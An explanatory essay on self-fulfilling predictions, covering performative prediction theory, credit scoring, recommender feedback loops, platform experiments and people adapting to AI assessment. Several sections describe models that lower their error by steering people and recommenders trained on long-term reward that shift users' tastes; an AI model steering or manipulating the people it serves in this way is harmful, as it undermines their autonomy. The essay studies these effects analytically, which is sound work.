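In 2005 the management scholars Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton argued that economic theories can become self-fulfilling even when they are false. Suppose a company assumes its employees are purely selfish, so it monitors them closely and pays them only for what it can measure. Employees who used to help each other may stop because they are no longer rewarded for helping or trusted to do it, and the company then sees the selfishness it expected.

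*Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-Fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics* (Felin and Foss, 2008) objects that there are important limits on false theories fulfilling themselves. Physical facts are one limit, as German foresters discovered when the soil under their spruce deteriorated. Incentives are another, because a false theory often costs its users money and gives other people a reason to act against it.

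MacKenzie accepts much of this for option prices. He imagines that Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake, so that their formula gave half or double the proper price, and that traders had adopted it anyway. Traders on the wrong side of each deal would have lost money steadily, and others would have profited easily from the error, so the formula could not have lasted. *Constructing a market, performing theory*, which MacKenzie wrote with Yuval Millo in 2003, also says that performativity has limits.

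Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2009) replied in *How and Why Theories Matter* by setting out when a theory can become self-fulfilling. People must know of the theory and be able to act on it, and its supporters must have the power to rearrange social and physical conditions to suit it. Ferraro and colleagues think economic theories often meet these conditions. Felin and Foss (2009) objected in a rejoinder that this account still ignored human nature and the limits of what is possible.

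The reply explains how a theory comes to be used, but not what happens when the facts contradict it. The objection is strongest where mistakes quickly lose money for someone who can correct them, as in an options market. The company that distrusts its employees may lose their goodwill without ever learning how much harm this did. A law school's reputation consists largely of people's opinions of it, so little else could prove a ranking wrong. False categories are therefore most likely to make themselves true where they concern other people's judgments, or where the losses come late or fall on people with no power to change the scheme.

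### What is wrong with a credit score that comes true?

A credit score predicts how likely someone is to repay a loan, and much of the harm from a mistaken score falls on the borrower. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, whom King and Mertens quote, argued in 2014 that scores can create the financial distress they are only supposed to indicate.

Suppose two people in the same financial position each borrow $10,000 for five years. One has a good score and pays 8% interest, or about $203 a month. The other has a bad score and pays 20%, or about $265. If each can spare only $230 a month, only the second borrower will fall behind. The lender's records will then show that the person with the bad score was the worse risk.

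The harm to the second borrower is an obvious objection, but King and Mertens ask what is wrong with self-fulfilling predictions in general, including those with good results. Their answer begins with what they call a process mistake, treating something as independent of one's own actions when it isn't. The lender in the example treats the bad risk as a fact about the borrower, although the lender's own interest rate helped make the borrower a bad risk.

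When a credit score helps cause the default it predicts, it is hard to hold anyone responsible. The scoring company can say it only made a prediction, the lender can say it only acted on one, and neither intended the default. Companies often make this worse by separating the analysts who build a model from the managers who use it, so nobody watches the whole process.

Checking predictions against results may not expose a mistake if acting on the predictions changes the results. King and Mertens imagine two police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high, without knowing that a software fault has made the forecasts random. One captain sends extra officers to the listed areas, and they record more crime there because more of them are looking. The other changes which officers visit those areas but not how many. After a month, the second captain sees that the forecasts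 were useless, while the first has figures that seem to confirm them.

The first captain will probably trust the next forecasts more. If the analysts also add the new crime figures to their data, the forecasts will change to reflect where the police went. A lender can make both mistakes. It can rely more on a score because the score seemed to work, and it can base the next version on defaults that high interest rates helped to cause. The formal theory of performative prediction covers where such retraining leads.

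This doesn't mean that credit scores are generally false. Some people with bad scores would have defaulted at any interest rate, and King and Mertens do not estimate how many defaults the scores cause. A lender could find out by offering the lower rate to a random sample of people with bad scores. If they defaulted less often than similar people who paid the higher rate, the difference would show how many defaults the higher rate had caused. But institutions often have to use predictions before anyone can run such a trial, so a record of past accuracy may be their only check.

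## What does the mathematics of self-influencing prediction show?

A forecast can change the thing it predicts and still come true. The economist Oskar Morgenstern doubted this in 1928, arguing that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that an accurate public forecast must exist if the outcome responds to the forecast continuously, meaning without sudden jumps.

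*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of later work, presents Simon's proof as a drawing. The forecast, ŷ, and the outcome that follows it, R(ŷ), both lie between 0 and 1. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. On the diagonal from bottom left to top right, the outcome equals the forecast. The curve R starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the curve is drawn without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal, and where they touch, ŷ = R(ŷ).

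Suppose some voters rally to whoever seems to be losing, so that a candidate's share of the vote is 66% minus a fifth of the forecast share. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 60%, the candidate will get 54%, but a forecast of 55% will be correct.

There may be more than one such forecast. In Merton's story of the bank run, a forecast that nobody will rush to withdraw money could come true once people read it, and so could a forecast that everyone will. If one came true, that would not show that the other would have failed.

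### Models that change their own data

A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person or case, and developers usually retrain it as new data arrive. In *Performative Prediction* (2021), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues founded the theory of what happens when the model has influenced those data. They describe a model by its parameters, a list of numbers written θ. Deploying the model leads to a mix of cases, each with features (such as a borrower's income) and an outcome (such as default). They write this mix as D(θ) and call the rule that links each model to its mix the distribution map. Ordinary machine-learning theory assumes that deploying a different model would not change the mix.

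Let Risk(θ, D) be the average error of model θ on data D. A model's performative risk is Risk(θ, D(θ)), its average error on the data that follow its own deployment. Two different models can then claim to be the best:

- A performatively stable model, θ_S, has the lowest error on the data it produces. Among all θ, it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S)), so retraining returns the same model.
- A performatively optimal model, θ_O, has the lowest performative risk. Among all θ, it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), where the data change along with the model.

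Stability is much easier to check than optimality, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. An analyst collects data after a model is deployed, fits the best model to those data and sees whether it matches the deployed one. To check optimality, the analyst would have to know what data would have resulted from deploying every other model.

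### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is +1 on some tosses and −1 on others. The forecaster announces that the chance of heads is 1/2 + θX, but the true chance is 1/2 + μX + εθX. μ is how much the feature itself affects the true chance, and ε is how strongly the forecast shifts that chance in the direction forecast. For example, ε would be positive if a teacher set easier work for students with low predicted scores.

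When μ and ε are both 0.2 and X is +1, the coin lands heads 70% of the time before anyone announces a forecast, so the best model has θ = 0.2. Once the forecaster uses that model, the chance rises to 74%, and retraining gives θ = 0.24. Further retraining gives 0.248 and then 0.2496, approaching the stable value, μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that value, the forecaster announces a 75% chance of heads, which matches how often the coin lands heads.

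The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333. The forecaster now announces 83.3%, though the coin lands heads only 76.7% of the time. Yet the average squared error is 0.1833, lower than the stable model's 0.1875 and the original model's 0.194. If p is the true chance of heads, the error is the sum of p(1 − p), which comes from the randomness of the toss, and (forecast − p)², which comes from the forecast being off. Compared with the stable model, exaggerating adds 0.0044 to the second part but takes 0.0086 off the first, because it moves the chance of heads further from 50%.

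Retraining would undo this gain. An analyst who fitted a new model to data collected under the optimal model would get θ = 0.267, which appears to cut the error from 0.1833 to 0.1789. But after the new model was deployed, the coin's odds would shift in response to its weaker forecast, and the error would rise to 0.186.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide performative risk into two parts. If φ is the model now in use and θ a possible replacement, then

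Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's error on today's data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The term in brackets is the change in error caused by moving the population. Reducing this term is steering: lowering a model's error by changing the people it predicts instead of by learning more about them. When the coin forecaster moves from the stable model to the optimal one, its error on today's data rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944. Steering then lowers the error by 0.0111, so the whole gain comes from changing the coin.

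A company could steer its users without meaning to. If it tried many versions of a model on different groups of users and kept whichever had the lowest error after deployment, it would favour versions that made users more predictable. A company that only retrained its model on its latest data would move toward a stable model instead.

Accuracy can also conflict with the purpose of a prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students may not graduate, so that schools can help them and prevent the predicted failure. A negative ε represents this effect in the coin model. With μ = 0.2 and ε = −0.2, the stable θ is 0.167 and the optimal θ is 0.143. At the optimum, the forecaster predicts a 35.7% chance of graduating for an at-risk student whose true chance is 32.9%. Understating the risk lowers the error because schools then do less to help, and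 less help makes failure easier to predict.

### Who has the power to steer

How far an operator can steer people depends on how much they change when its system changes. *Performative Power* (2022) defines a measure of this. For each person u in a population U, let z(u) be that person's data now and z_f(u) what the data would be if the firm made some change f to its algorithm. Then

P is the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u), averaged over U and maximized over all the changes f available to the firm.

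Suppose a video platform can reorder its home page, and a researcher defines distance as the change in minutes a day that a person spends on cooking videos. If the most effective reordering would change viewing time by ten minutes for half the users and not at all for the rest, the platform's performative power is five minutes. The result depends on the distance the researcher picks, and counting minutes would miss a change in what viewers think good cooking is.

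Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that, under certain regularity conditions, the most a firm can gain by steering is proportional to its performative power. A firm with no such power has to take the population as it is, as a small trader has to accept the market price. In a simple economic model, this power is greatest for a monopoly and grows when the firm can personalise its decisions. It falls to zero when two firms offer services that are perfect substitutes.

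That last result concerns what one firm can achieve by changing its own algorithm, so it doesn't show that competition would keep an AI company from imposing its categories. If two rivals trained similar models on similar data, each could have little performative power, and their users could still have no other set of categories to choose.

### When does retraining settle down?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

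ε < γ/β.

Here ε, the population's sensitivity, limits how far the data can move when the model changes. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. Distance between datasets is measured by the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average shift in the cases that would turn one set into the other. γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values, and β measures how much the slope of the error can change when the data change. In words, the population must respond weakly compared with how firmly the data pin down the best model. Each round of retraining then multiplies the remaining gap by at most εβ/γ. In the first coin example, the gap shrinks to a fifth of its size each round.

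Beyond the threshold, retraining can fail, and there may be no quick alternative. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding even an approximately stable model can then be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Computer scientists doubt that an efficient method exists for either problem. The result holds even when the model is scored by squared error and the population responds to it linearly.

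When people's response to a forecast jumps suddenly, there may be no stable forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine drivers leaving a concert with a navigation app that recommends the quickest route. Suppose θ is the forecast chance that a back road will jam. If θ is 1/2 or less, everyone takes the road and it jams; if θ is higher, nobody does and the road stays clear. No value of θ is stable, and an app retrained on the latest evening's traffic will alternate between forecasting 0 and 1 forever.

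Real institutions create such jumps whenever they act on a cut-off, for example when a doctor treats every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) therefore call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice".

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), by the same two researchers, avoids this problem by letting the operator choose at random among several models. It considers "no-regret" learning methods, whose average error over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, and proves that a random mix of the models such a method produces becomes stable however the population responds. In the back-road example, retraining on every past evening instead of only the latest is enough to make the forecasts settle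 near 1/2. No fixed forecast would have had a lower error on the same evenings, though drivers learn very little from a forecast that a jam has a 50% chance of happening.

Finding a stable mix can still take many deployments. With Farina and Perdomo's fastest method, the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and they prove that no method can do much better when high accuracy is required. They note that a large platform might deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

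Most of these guarantees also assume that the developer sees everyone's outcome, but a lender learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on accepted cases can mislead the process and remove the guarantee of reaching a stable model. Outside events can also shift the data. A recession, for example, would change the default rate whatever the lender did. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models data that shift in response to both predictions and outside events. Developers also have to estimate the population's sensitivity from limited data, and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) shows that uncertainty carries over from one round of retraining to the next.

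### How little stability proves

At a stable point, the data give the operator no reason to change the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. A different model might still do much better on the data that its own use would produce.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a stable forecast can predict poorly. A forecaster announces a probability p for some event. The event's true probability is then p + 0.01 if p is 0.5 or less, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. No single forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it will be right on average. The event will happen about half the time, as announced, and the average squared error will be about 0.25. If the forecaster always announced 0 instead, the event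 would happen 1% of the time and the error would be only 0.01. Always announcing 1 would give the same error.

The fifty-fifty forecast is calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the forecaster says they will. Perdomo proves that calibrated forecasts are always attainable, even when the response has jumps, and that an efficient method can find them. But in this example the calibrated forecast has the highest error and explains none of the variation in outcomes. An outsider who saw only the forecasts and results would conclude that the event was inherently unpredictable and might not suspect that the forecasts influenced it.

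The alternative, choosing the forecast with the lowest error, is not obviously better. The forecasts with the lowest error are 0 and 1, and announcing either one makes it nearly true. So the mathematics can identify the most accurate forecast, but it gives no reason to want the event to happen or not.

### Signals the model does not control

Retraining can do better when the data also reflect something that the model does not influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, calls this a stable signal and gives a video's quality as an example. Suppose a platform gives more prominence to videos with higher predicted watch time, so that average watch time is 0.1 × quality + 0.9 × predicted watch time. Measured in minutes, quality is ten for a good video and five for a poor one, but the first model predicts five for the good video and ten for the poor one. Each retraining closes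 a tenth of the gap between a video's predicted watch time and its quality, so the good video ranks first after seven rounds.

If b is greater than 1, ordinary retraining makes the predictions grow without limit. Hardt proves that developers can prevent this by shrinking the predictions enough at each round, which is a form of regularisation. The predicted minutes may still be wrong, but the ranking is correct however strong the feedback is.

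This is a serious reply to the worry that feedback will hide the truth, but the ranking result depends on feedback being equally strong for every video. Hardt also gives a formula for uneven feedback, in which each prediction settles at its stable part divided by 1 − b. A video with a stable part of 10 and b = 0.5 settles at 20. One with a stable part of 8 and b = 0.7 settles at about 26.7, so the worse video permanently ranks first.

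The signal also has to stay independent of the model. If viewers' idea of quality shifts towards whatever the platform shows them, the retrained model will shift with it. Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on the output of earlier models. If fresh human writing makes up a tenth of the training text in each round, the gap between the model's output and human writing shrinks by a tenth per round. This assumes that people don't change how they write in response to the models.

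### Two schemes that both come true

In all these results, the researcher fixes the possible features and labels in advance. The distribution map can describe a rise in defaults or essay length, but not the loss of a distinction that was never among the features. The theory would represent the changed concept of good writing in the essay-grader example only as a new relation between the features and the label "good".

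An invented example shows how two category schemes could each seem correct. People are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, so they form no natural groups. Their position could represent any trait that varies by degrees, such as how formally they write. One scheme has two types, at 1/4 and 3/4, and another has three, at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. The example assumes that in each round, everyone moves 20% of the way towards the nearest type in the scheme they live under.

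Each round shrinks a group to 80% of its previous width, so after five rounds its width is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of what it was at the start. Under the two-type scheme, people then lie between 0.168 and 0.332 or between 0.668 and 0.832, which leaves the middle third of the line empty. Under the three-type scheme, a third of the population lies between 0.445 and 0.555, near the centre of the region that the two-type scheme leaves empty.

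An auditor could compare the schemes by the average squared distance from each person to the nearest type:

| Population | Error with two types | Error with three types |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.0208 | 0.0093 |
| After five rounds under two types | 0.0022 | 0.0092 |
| After five rounds under three types | 0.0219 | 0.0010 |

At the start, three types fit better than two because they divide the line more finely. After five rounds under the two-type scheme, two types fit about four times better than three. After five rounds under the three-type scheme, three types fit about 22 times better than two. In both cases, the error of the scheme in use falls by about 89%, entirely through steering. An honest auditor in either case would find real gaps between the groups and recommend the scheme already in use.

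Retraining would not reveal the problem, because the best positions for two types are 1/4 and 3/4 at the start and after every round, and the three-type scheme is equally stable. Hardt's result does not solve the problem either, because the original population had no groups for retraining to recover.

The outcome is milder if people are also pulled back towards their starting points. If everyone moves 20% of the way back in each round, the groups settle at half their original width, with gaps between them as wide as the groups themselves. An auditor would still find the scheme's types in the data, but if the operator withdrew the scheme, people would drift back and the gaps would close.

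## What do recommender systems show about this feedback?

Recommender systems choose which videos, songs, products or posts each person sees, usually by predicting what that person will click on, play or buy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that such a prediction can be self-fulfilling, because people are more likely to watch a video the platform displays prominently. The platform then trains its next model on a record of what people watched.

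### How a recommender learns from its own choices

Suppose a listener likes jazz and folk equally and plays half the songs of each kind that a music service shows. By chance, the service first shows six jazz songs and four folk songs, so the listener plays three jazz songs and two folk songs. If the service counts plays and ignores how often it showed each kind, its estimate of the listener's taste will wrongly favor jazz.

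If the service then divides its slots in proportion to the latest plays, the split will stay at about 60 to 40, and the listener's record will continue to reflect an accident. If it favours the leading genre more strongly, for instance by dividing slots in proportion to the square of the plays, jazz will get 69% of the slots in the second round, 84% in the third and 96% in the fourth, even though the listener's taste has not changed.

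Dividing plays by showings would correct this mistake, since the listener played each kind half the times it was shown. But the service has little data on songs it rarely shows, so its estimates for them remain uncertain, and it may default to generally popular songs. Researchers call this tendency popularity bias.

Listeners would recognise jazz and folk as categories, but platforms also sort their users, often without telling them. A Cosmos Institute essay describes interest labels such as "classic movie buff" deep in Twitter's settings. The writer could delete labels that seemed wrong, but the algorithm kept testing new ones.

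### Simulating the loop

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) published an early simulation of this process in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They gave 100 imaginary users fixed tastes, added ten new items every round, and compared six ways of recommending them. One method showed items at random, and another was an ideal recommender that knew how much each user would enjoy every item. In one version, they trained each algorithm once, after 50 rounds, then ran the simulation for 50 more. In the other, they trained each algorithm after ten rounds and retrained it every round until the hundredth.

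To see whether people's choices were converging, the researchers paired each user with the one the algorithm rated most similar. They then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. If two people had each watched ten films and five were the same, they would score 5/15, or a third. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should like similar things, so the researchers compared each score with the overlap under ideal recommendations.

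After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. With repeated retraining, it rose above that level under every method except random recommendation, and it kept rising without making users better off. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices had converged most with their partner's. They resemble the students who conform outwardly to an essay grader, except that they may not know they are conforming.

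The loop also affects how developers judge their systems. Chaney and colleagues warn that testing new algorithms on a platform's data favours those that resemble the one already running there. A developer might reject a very different recommender because users never had the chance to choose the items it would have shown them.

A simulation can also include changing tastes, but it has to assume how they change. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), a click slightly raises a user's interest in an item and ignoring the item lowers it. Over 5,000 steps, averaged across 30 runs, every recommender except a random one quickly narrowed its selection to the few items that this feedback reinforced most. Under these rules, even random recommendations would eventually push interests to extremes. The recommender affects only how fast this happens,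 unless it keeps adding new items and limits how often it repeats old ones.

In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm to simulate two years of choices under eight recommenders, each retrained monthly. They varied how often people followed the recommendations. In most cases, people who followed them more often made more varied individual choices. On the Amazon data, however, people's choices also became more concentrated on the same popular items. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few items account for nearly all sales. Under one algorithm, it rose from 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. On the Last.fm data, it changed little.

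Each person's choices also became less varied over the two simulated years, however often people followed recommendations, even if they never did. The recommender therefore cannot be the whole cause. The way the simulation represents independent choice may be part of it, since it draws 40% of the items a person considers from that person's own favourites and another 40% from what is popular with everyone.

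### Changing the order of search results

Experiments on real people show that ranking has a large immediate effect on what they click. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured the performative power of search engines. They persuaded 85 people to install a browser extension that sometimes swapped search results at random before the page appeared. Over five months it recorded 56,971 clicks, almost all on Google.

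Google's top result received 43% of clicks when it stayed in place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place. When the extension moved it down two places, it lost more than half its clicks. Google could therefore take at least 19 of every 100 clicks away from a page by moving it down one place. *Performative Power* had estimated a smaller effect from older data on search ads, where an ad got 21% more clicks in the top slot than in the one below.

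Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. A search engine that judged its ranking only by clicks would therefore have found support for every order the researchers tried. The same was true of the two-type and three-type schemes in the invented example, but these were ordinary web searches. But Google's own top choice drew more clicks in first place than other results did there, so its ranking also reflected what people wanted. The researchers recruited the participants personally, which makes the exact percentages uncertain, but the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain when a result dropped two places.

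### Better recommendations at Netflix

Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), who all worked at Netflix, found in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* that improving the company's recommender made viewing less concentrated on a few hits. We would expect the opposite if popularity bias simply grew with time. In an experiment with more than 8.5 million subscribers, Netflix gave one group a frozen version of its recommender for 60 days in early 2025, while another group got every improvement as engineers released it.

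The improved recommender showed fewer titles from the most popular 5% and more from the next 45%, with little change for the least popular half. Concentration, measured by squaring each title's share of the total and adding up the squares, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for actual viewing. People also watched slightly more, and a slightly larger share of what they started came from recommendations.

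The researchers attribute this to the better model needing less data to predict who would enjoy a moderately popular title, so it defaults to hits less often. The result is good evidence that popularity bias can shrink. But the experiment compared a newer recommender with a slightly older one, so it can't show what people would have watched without a recommender.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a statistical model of Netflix viewing to estimate that recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that the user will play it. Targeting, which means showing titles to the people whose choices a recommendation is most likely to change, accounts for seven times as much of the difference in viewing as this general effect of exposure. Netflix therefore seems to gain more from finding the right viewer than from promoting a title to everyone. Both involve influence,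 however, since a well-targeted recommendation changes what somebody watches.

### Switching a feed on and off

Social media experiments have also tested whether ranking changes what people think. A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. This changed the political content they saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Evidence about YouTube is mixed. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one audit that found a filter bubble, especially for right-leaning users. It also describes an audit of 800 political channels that found the algorithm favoured mainstream and neutral content. Jiang and colleagues cite 2015 work on Facebook that found users' own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers.

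A newer experiment on X, formerly Twitter, makes it harder to separate the two. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Some had to switch feeds, and others kept the one they already used.

Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved their opinions in a conservative direction. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritize issues that Republicans stressed, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither change altered which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

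The researchers think the accounts people follow explain much of this difference. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and people who had newly switched to it became more likely to follow such accounts. A chronological feed shows posts from accounts a user follows, so it would keep showing those activists' posts after the algorithm was turned off. By the end, the chronological feeds available to people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. A study could easily classify the new follows as users' own choices, although the algorithm had helped bring them about.

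This resembles the thought experiment of switching off the essay grader, with the list of followed accounts in place of textbooks and lesson plans. But the researchers did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those who lost it had mostly been using X's default setting, while those who gained it had earlier chosen to avoid it. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other measured differences, but the two groups may also have differed in ways they could not measure.

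Ranking can change people's feelings about the other political party if someone designs it to. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a browser extension that moved posts on X up or down the feed if they scored high for hostility to political opponents and for anti-democratic attitudes. This changed affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one. X's own algorithm had left that gap unchanged.

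### Why simulations and experiments differ

The simulations mostly predict a gradual narrowing, while the experiments show large effects on clicks, smaller ones on opinions and, at Netflix, a slight broadening. One reason for the difference is that Barlacchi and colleagues simulated two years, while the Netflix and X experiments lasted about two months. Simulations can also include a world without recommendations, but most people in the experiments had been receiving them for years before the experiments began.

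The two methods also measure different things. People's playlists could become more alike without any change in their politics, or the reverse. Simulations depend on assumptions about how people choose, and Barlacchi and colleagues note earlier findings that changing these assumptions can substantially change the predicted variety.

Longer experiments would help, but few outsiders can run them. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that independent researchers usually cannot alter a platform's ranking or see everything its users saw, while the platforms constantly run experiments they don't publish. Open networks such as Bluesky partly solve this, because anyone can build a feed there and randomise what it shows, but their users may differ from those of larger platforms.

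### Musicians, studios and other producers

A recommender can also change what people make. Chicago's elevator operators mixed wheat until it just met a grade, and studios or musicians might similarly tailor their work to what a platform promotes. Chaney and colleagues noted that Amazon and Netflix were already producing programmes based on data about what their customers watched. Recommendations would then influence which programmes are made as well as which ones people see.

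Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommenders make moderately popular titles more worthwhile to produce. They cite earlier research documenting sustained production of medium-budget films in the streaming era, which fits this idea but doesn't show that recommendations were the cause. Their own experiment could not have detected a response from studios. It lasted two months, which is a short time to make a series, and both groups of subscribers chose from the same catalogue, so any new programme would have reached both.

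A platform's categories can affect producers more directly through genre labels. Suppose a music service notices that the same people listen to forty little-known electronic musicians, so it names them "glasswave" and gives them a playlist. Other musicians copy the sound to get onto the playlist, newcomers call themselves glasswave artists, and listeners start searching for the word. A year later, the service's data contain a large and distinct group of songs, and glasswave looks like a genre the service discovered rather than one it helped create.

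The service might have named a scene that was already growing, so the playlist's growth would not prove that the label had helped to make the scene. Psychiatrists who believed in multiple personality gave a similar explanation for their rising number of patients. Researchers would need recordings from before the label existed to see whether the music became more uniform afterwards. They could also compare musicians who barely made the playlist with similar ones who barely missed it. If both groups changed their sound equally, or if the scene grew just as fast on services that never used the name, the label probably had little effect.

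Such a study could still miss a change in what people mean by the genre. Musicians who complained that the playlist had ruined glasswave would still have their own idea of it, like the farmers who insisted that some No. 2 wheat was better than the rest. If people could explain glasswave only by pointing to the playlist, the platform's category would have replaced the musicians' idea.

### Do commercial systems make people more predictable?

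Nora Ammann argues in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* that commercial pressure pushes firms to make their customers more predictable. Predictable customers are easier to profit from, for example through advertising, and a firm with enough performative power can steer its customers. She therefore expects such firms to push people towards simpler, more uniform or more polarised tastes, and cites studies of popularity bias as early signs. She imagines an AI assistant that gets better at its job by narrowing its user's tastes until the user always wants a burger and fries.

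A researcher who worked on *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* replied beneath the essay that most recommenders are not optimized to make people predictable. They select whatever is most likely to get a click now, without accounting for later effects. Clickbait can get that click and make the person harder to predict later. If people's tastes also become more alike, that is a side effect, as was the change in how people got information when television arrived.

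According to the reply, systems trained on long-term reward are more dangerous. Suppose a platform can show someone a video with a 60% chance of a click that leaves their tastes alone, or one with a 50% chance that draws them into a genre and raises the chance of a click to 80% on each of the next ten visits. A recommender that maximises only the chance of the next click will pick the first video. But over all eleven visits, leaving the person's tastes alone brings an average of 6.6 clicks and changing them brings 8.5, so training on the total favours changing them. The change that brings the most clicks need not make people more predictable. The reply adds that many recommenders are already moving towards this kind of long-term training.

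Ammann largely agreed. She accepted that current recommenders are short-sighted and said that the pressure towards predictability comes from combining prediction with the commercial setting in which firms use it. In her view, whether an influence is a side effect depends on where one draws the boundary of the optimising system. A company may have a long-term aim even if the algorithm it uses has none. An economy that relied heavily on AI could also exert the same pressure without any single system planning it.

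Netflix shows why the boundary matters. Aridor and colleagues report that its engineers test each change to the recommender separately, and that the recommender uses plays and ratings as proxies for long-term subscriber retention. Choosing versions through these tests could steer viewers even if each ranking model optimized only one step ahead.

The Netflix results count against the simplest form of Ammann's prediction, since commercial improvements made viewing less concentrated. But viewing can vary widely across a population even if each person's choices are predictable. If a million subscribers each watched a different series, and each series was the one Netflix had recommended, viewing would be extremely varied and almost perfectly predictable. A direct test would check whether months of recommendations make each person's choices easier to predict, including choices they make away from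 the platform.

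## Are people already changing what they do to suit AI systems?

Many job applicants now know that software will assess them, and the European Union, Illinois and New York City have passed laws requiring organisations to disclose this. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. People who expected an AI to assess them emphasised their analytical side and played down intuition and emotion, compared with people who expected a human. The researchers call this the AI assessment effect.

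### Guessing what an AI wants

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. The researchers randomly told each person that either an AI or a human would assess how they approached a task, but did not describe the task. On a seven-point scale, people expecting an AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). Both gaps are a little over 0.4 standard deviations, a small to medium effect by psychologists' conventions. Four replications gave effects between 0.22 and 0.72.

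Applicants try to impress human assessors too, so another study included people who described themselves without being assessed. Their average analytical score was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people expecting a human assessor and 5.85 for people expecting an AI. Expecting an AI therefore raised the average more than twice as much as expecting a human did.

Goergen and colleagues also ran a version in which the application was real rather than imaginary. They asked 1,789 people to rank eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. Participants knew that the ranking would decide whether they could join an exclusive pool of research participants. The ranks of the four analytical attributes could add up to anything from 10, if all four came first, to 26, if all four came last. The median total was 18, exactly halfway, among people who expected a person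 to assess them, and 16, which is more analytical, among those who expected an algorithm.

The evidence from real hiring is weaker. The researchers advertised two event-planner jobs on the freelancing site Upwork that differed only in whether an AI or a human would assess applicants. The 278 applicants rated themselves on a scale from intuitive (1) to analytical (7), averaging 4.41 when the assessor was an AI and 4.02 when it was a human. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers could not guarantee that the two groups were alike. They also surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test. Those who suspected an algorithm was judging them were more likely to say they had adjusted their behaviour, but the correlation was only 0.12.

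Nobody had told the participants what the AI valued, and most assumed it would care more about analysis than a human would. To test whether this belief caused the effect, Goergen and colleagues asked some people to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. These people then ranked the attributes much as others did for a human assessor, with a median of 20, while people who kept their first assumption had a median of 18. In a further study, the researchers told people that it was a mistake to think algorithms could not deal with emotion and intuition. These people presented themselves as more intuitive to the algorithm than to a person, which reversed the original effect.

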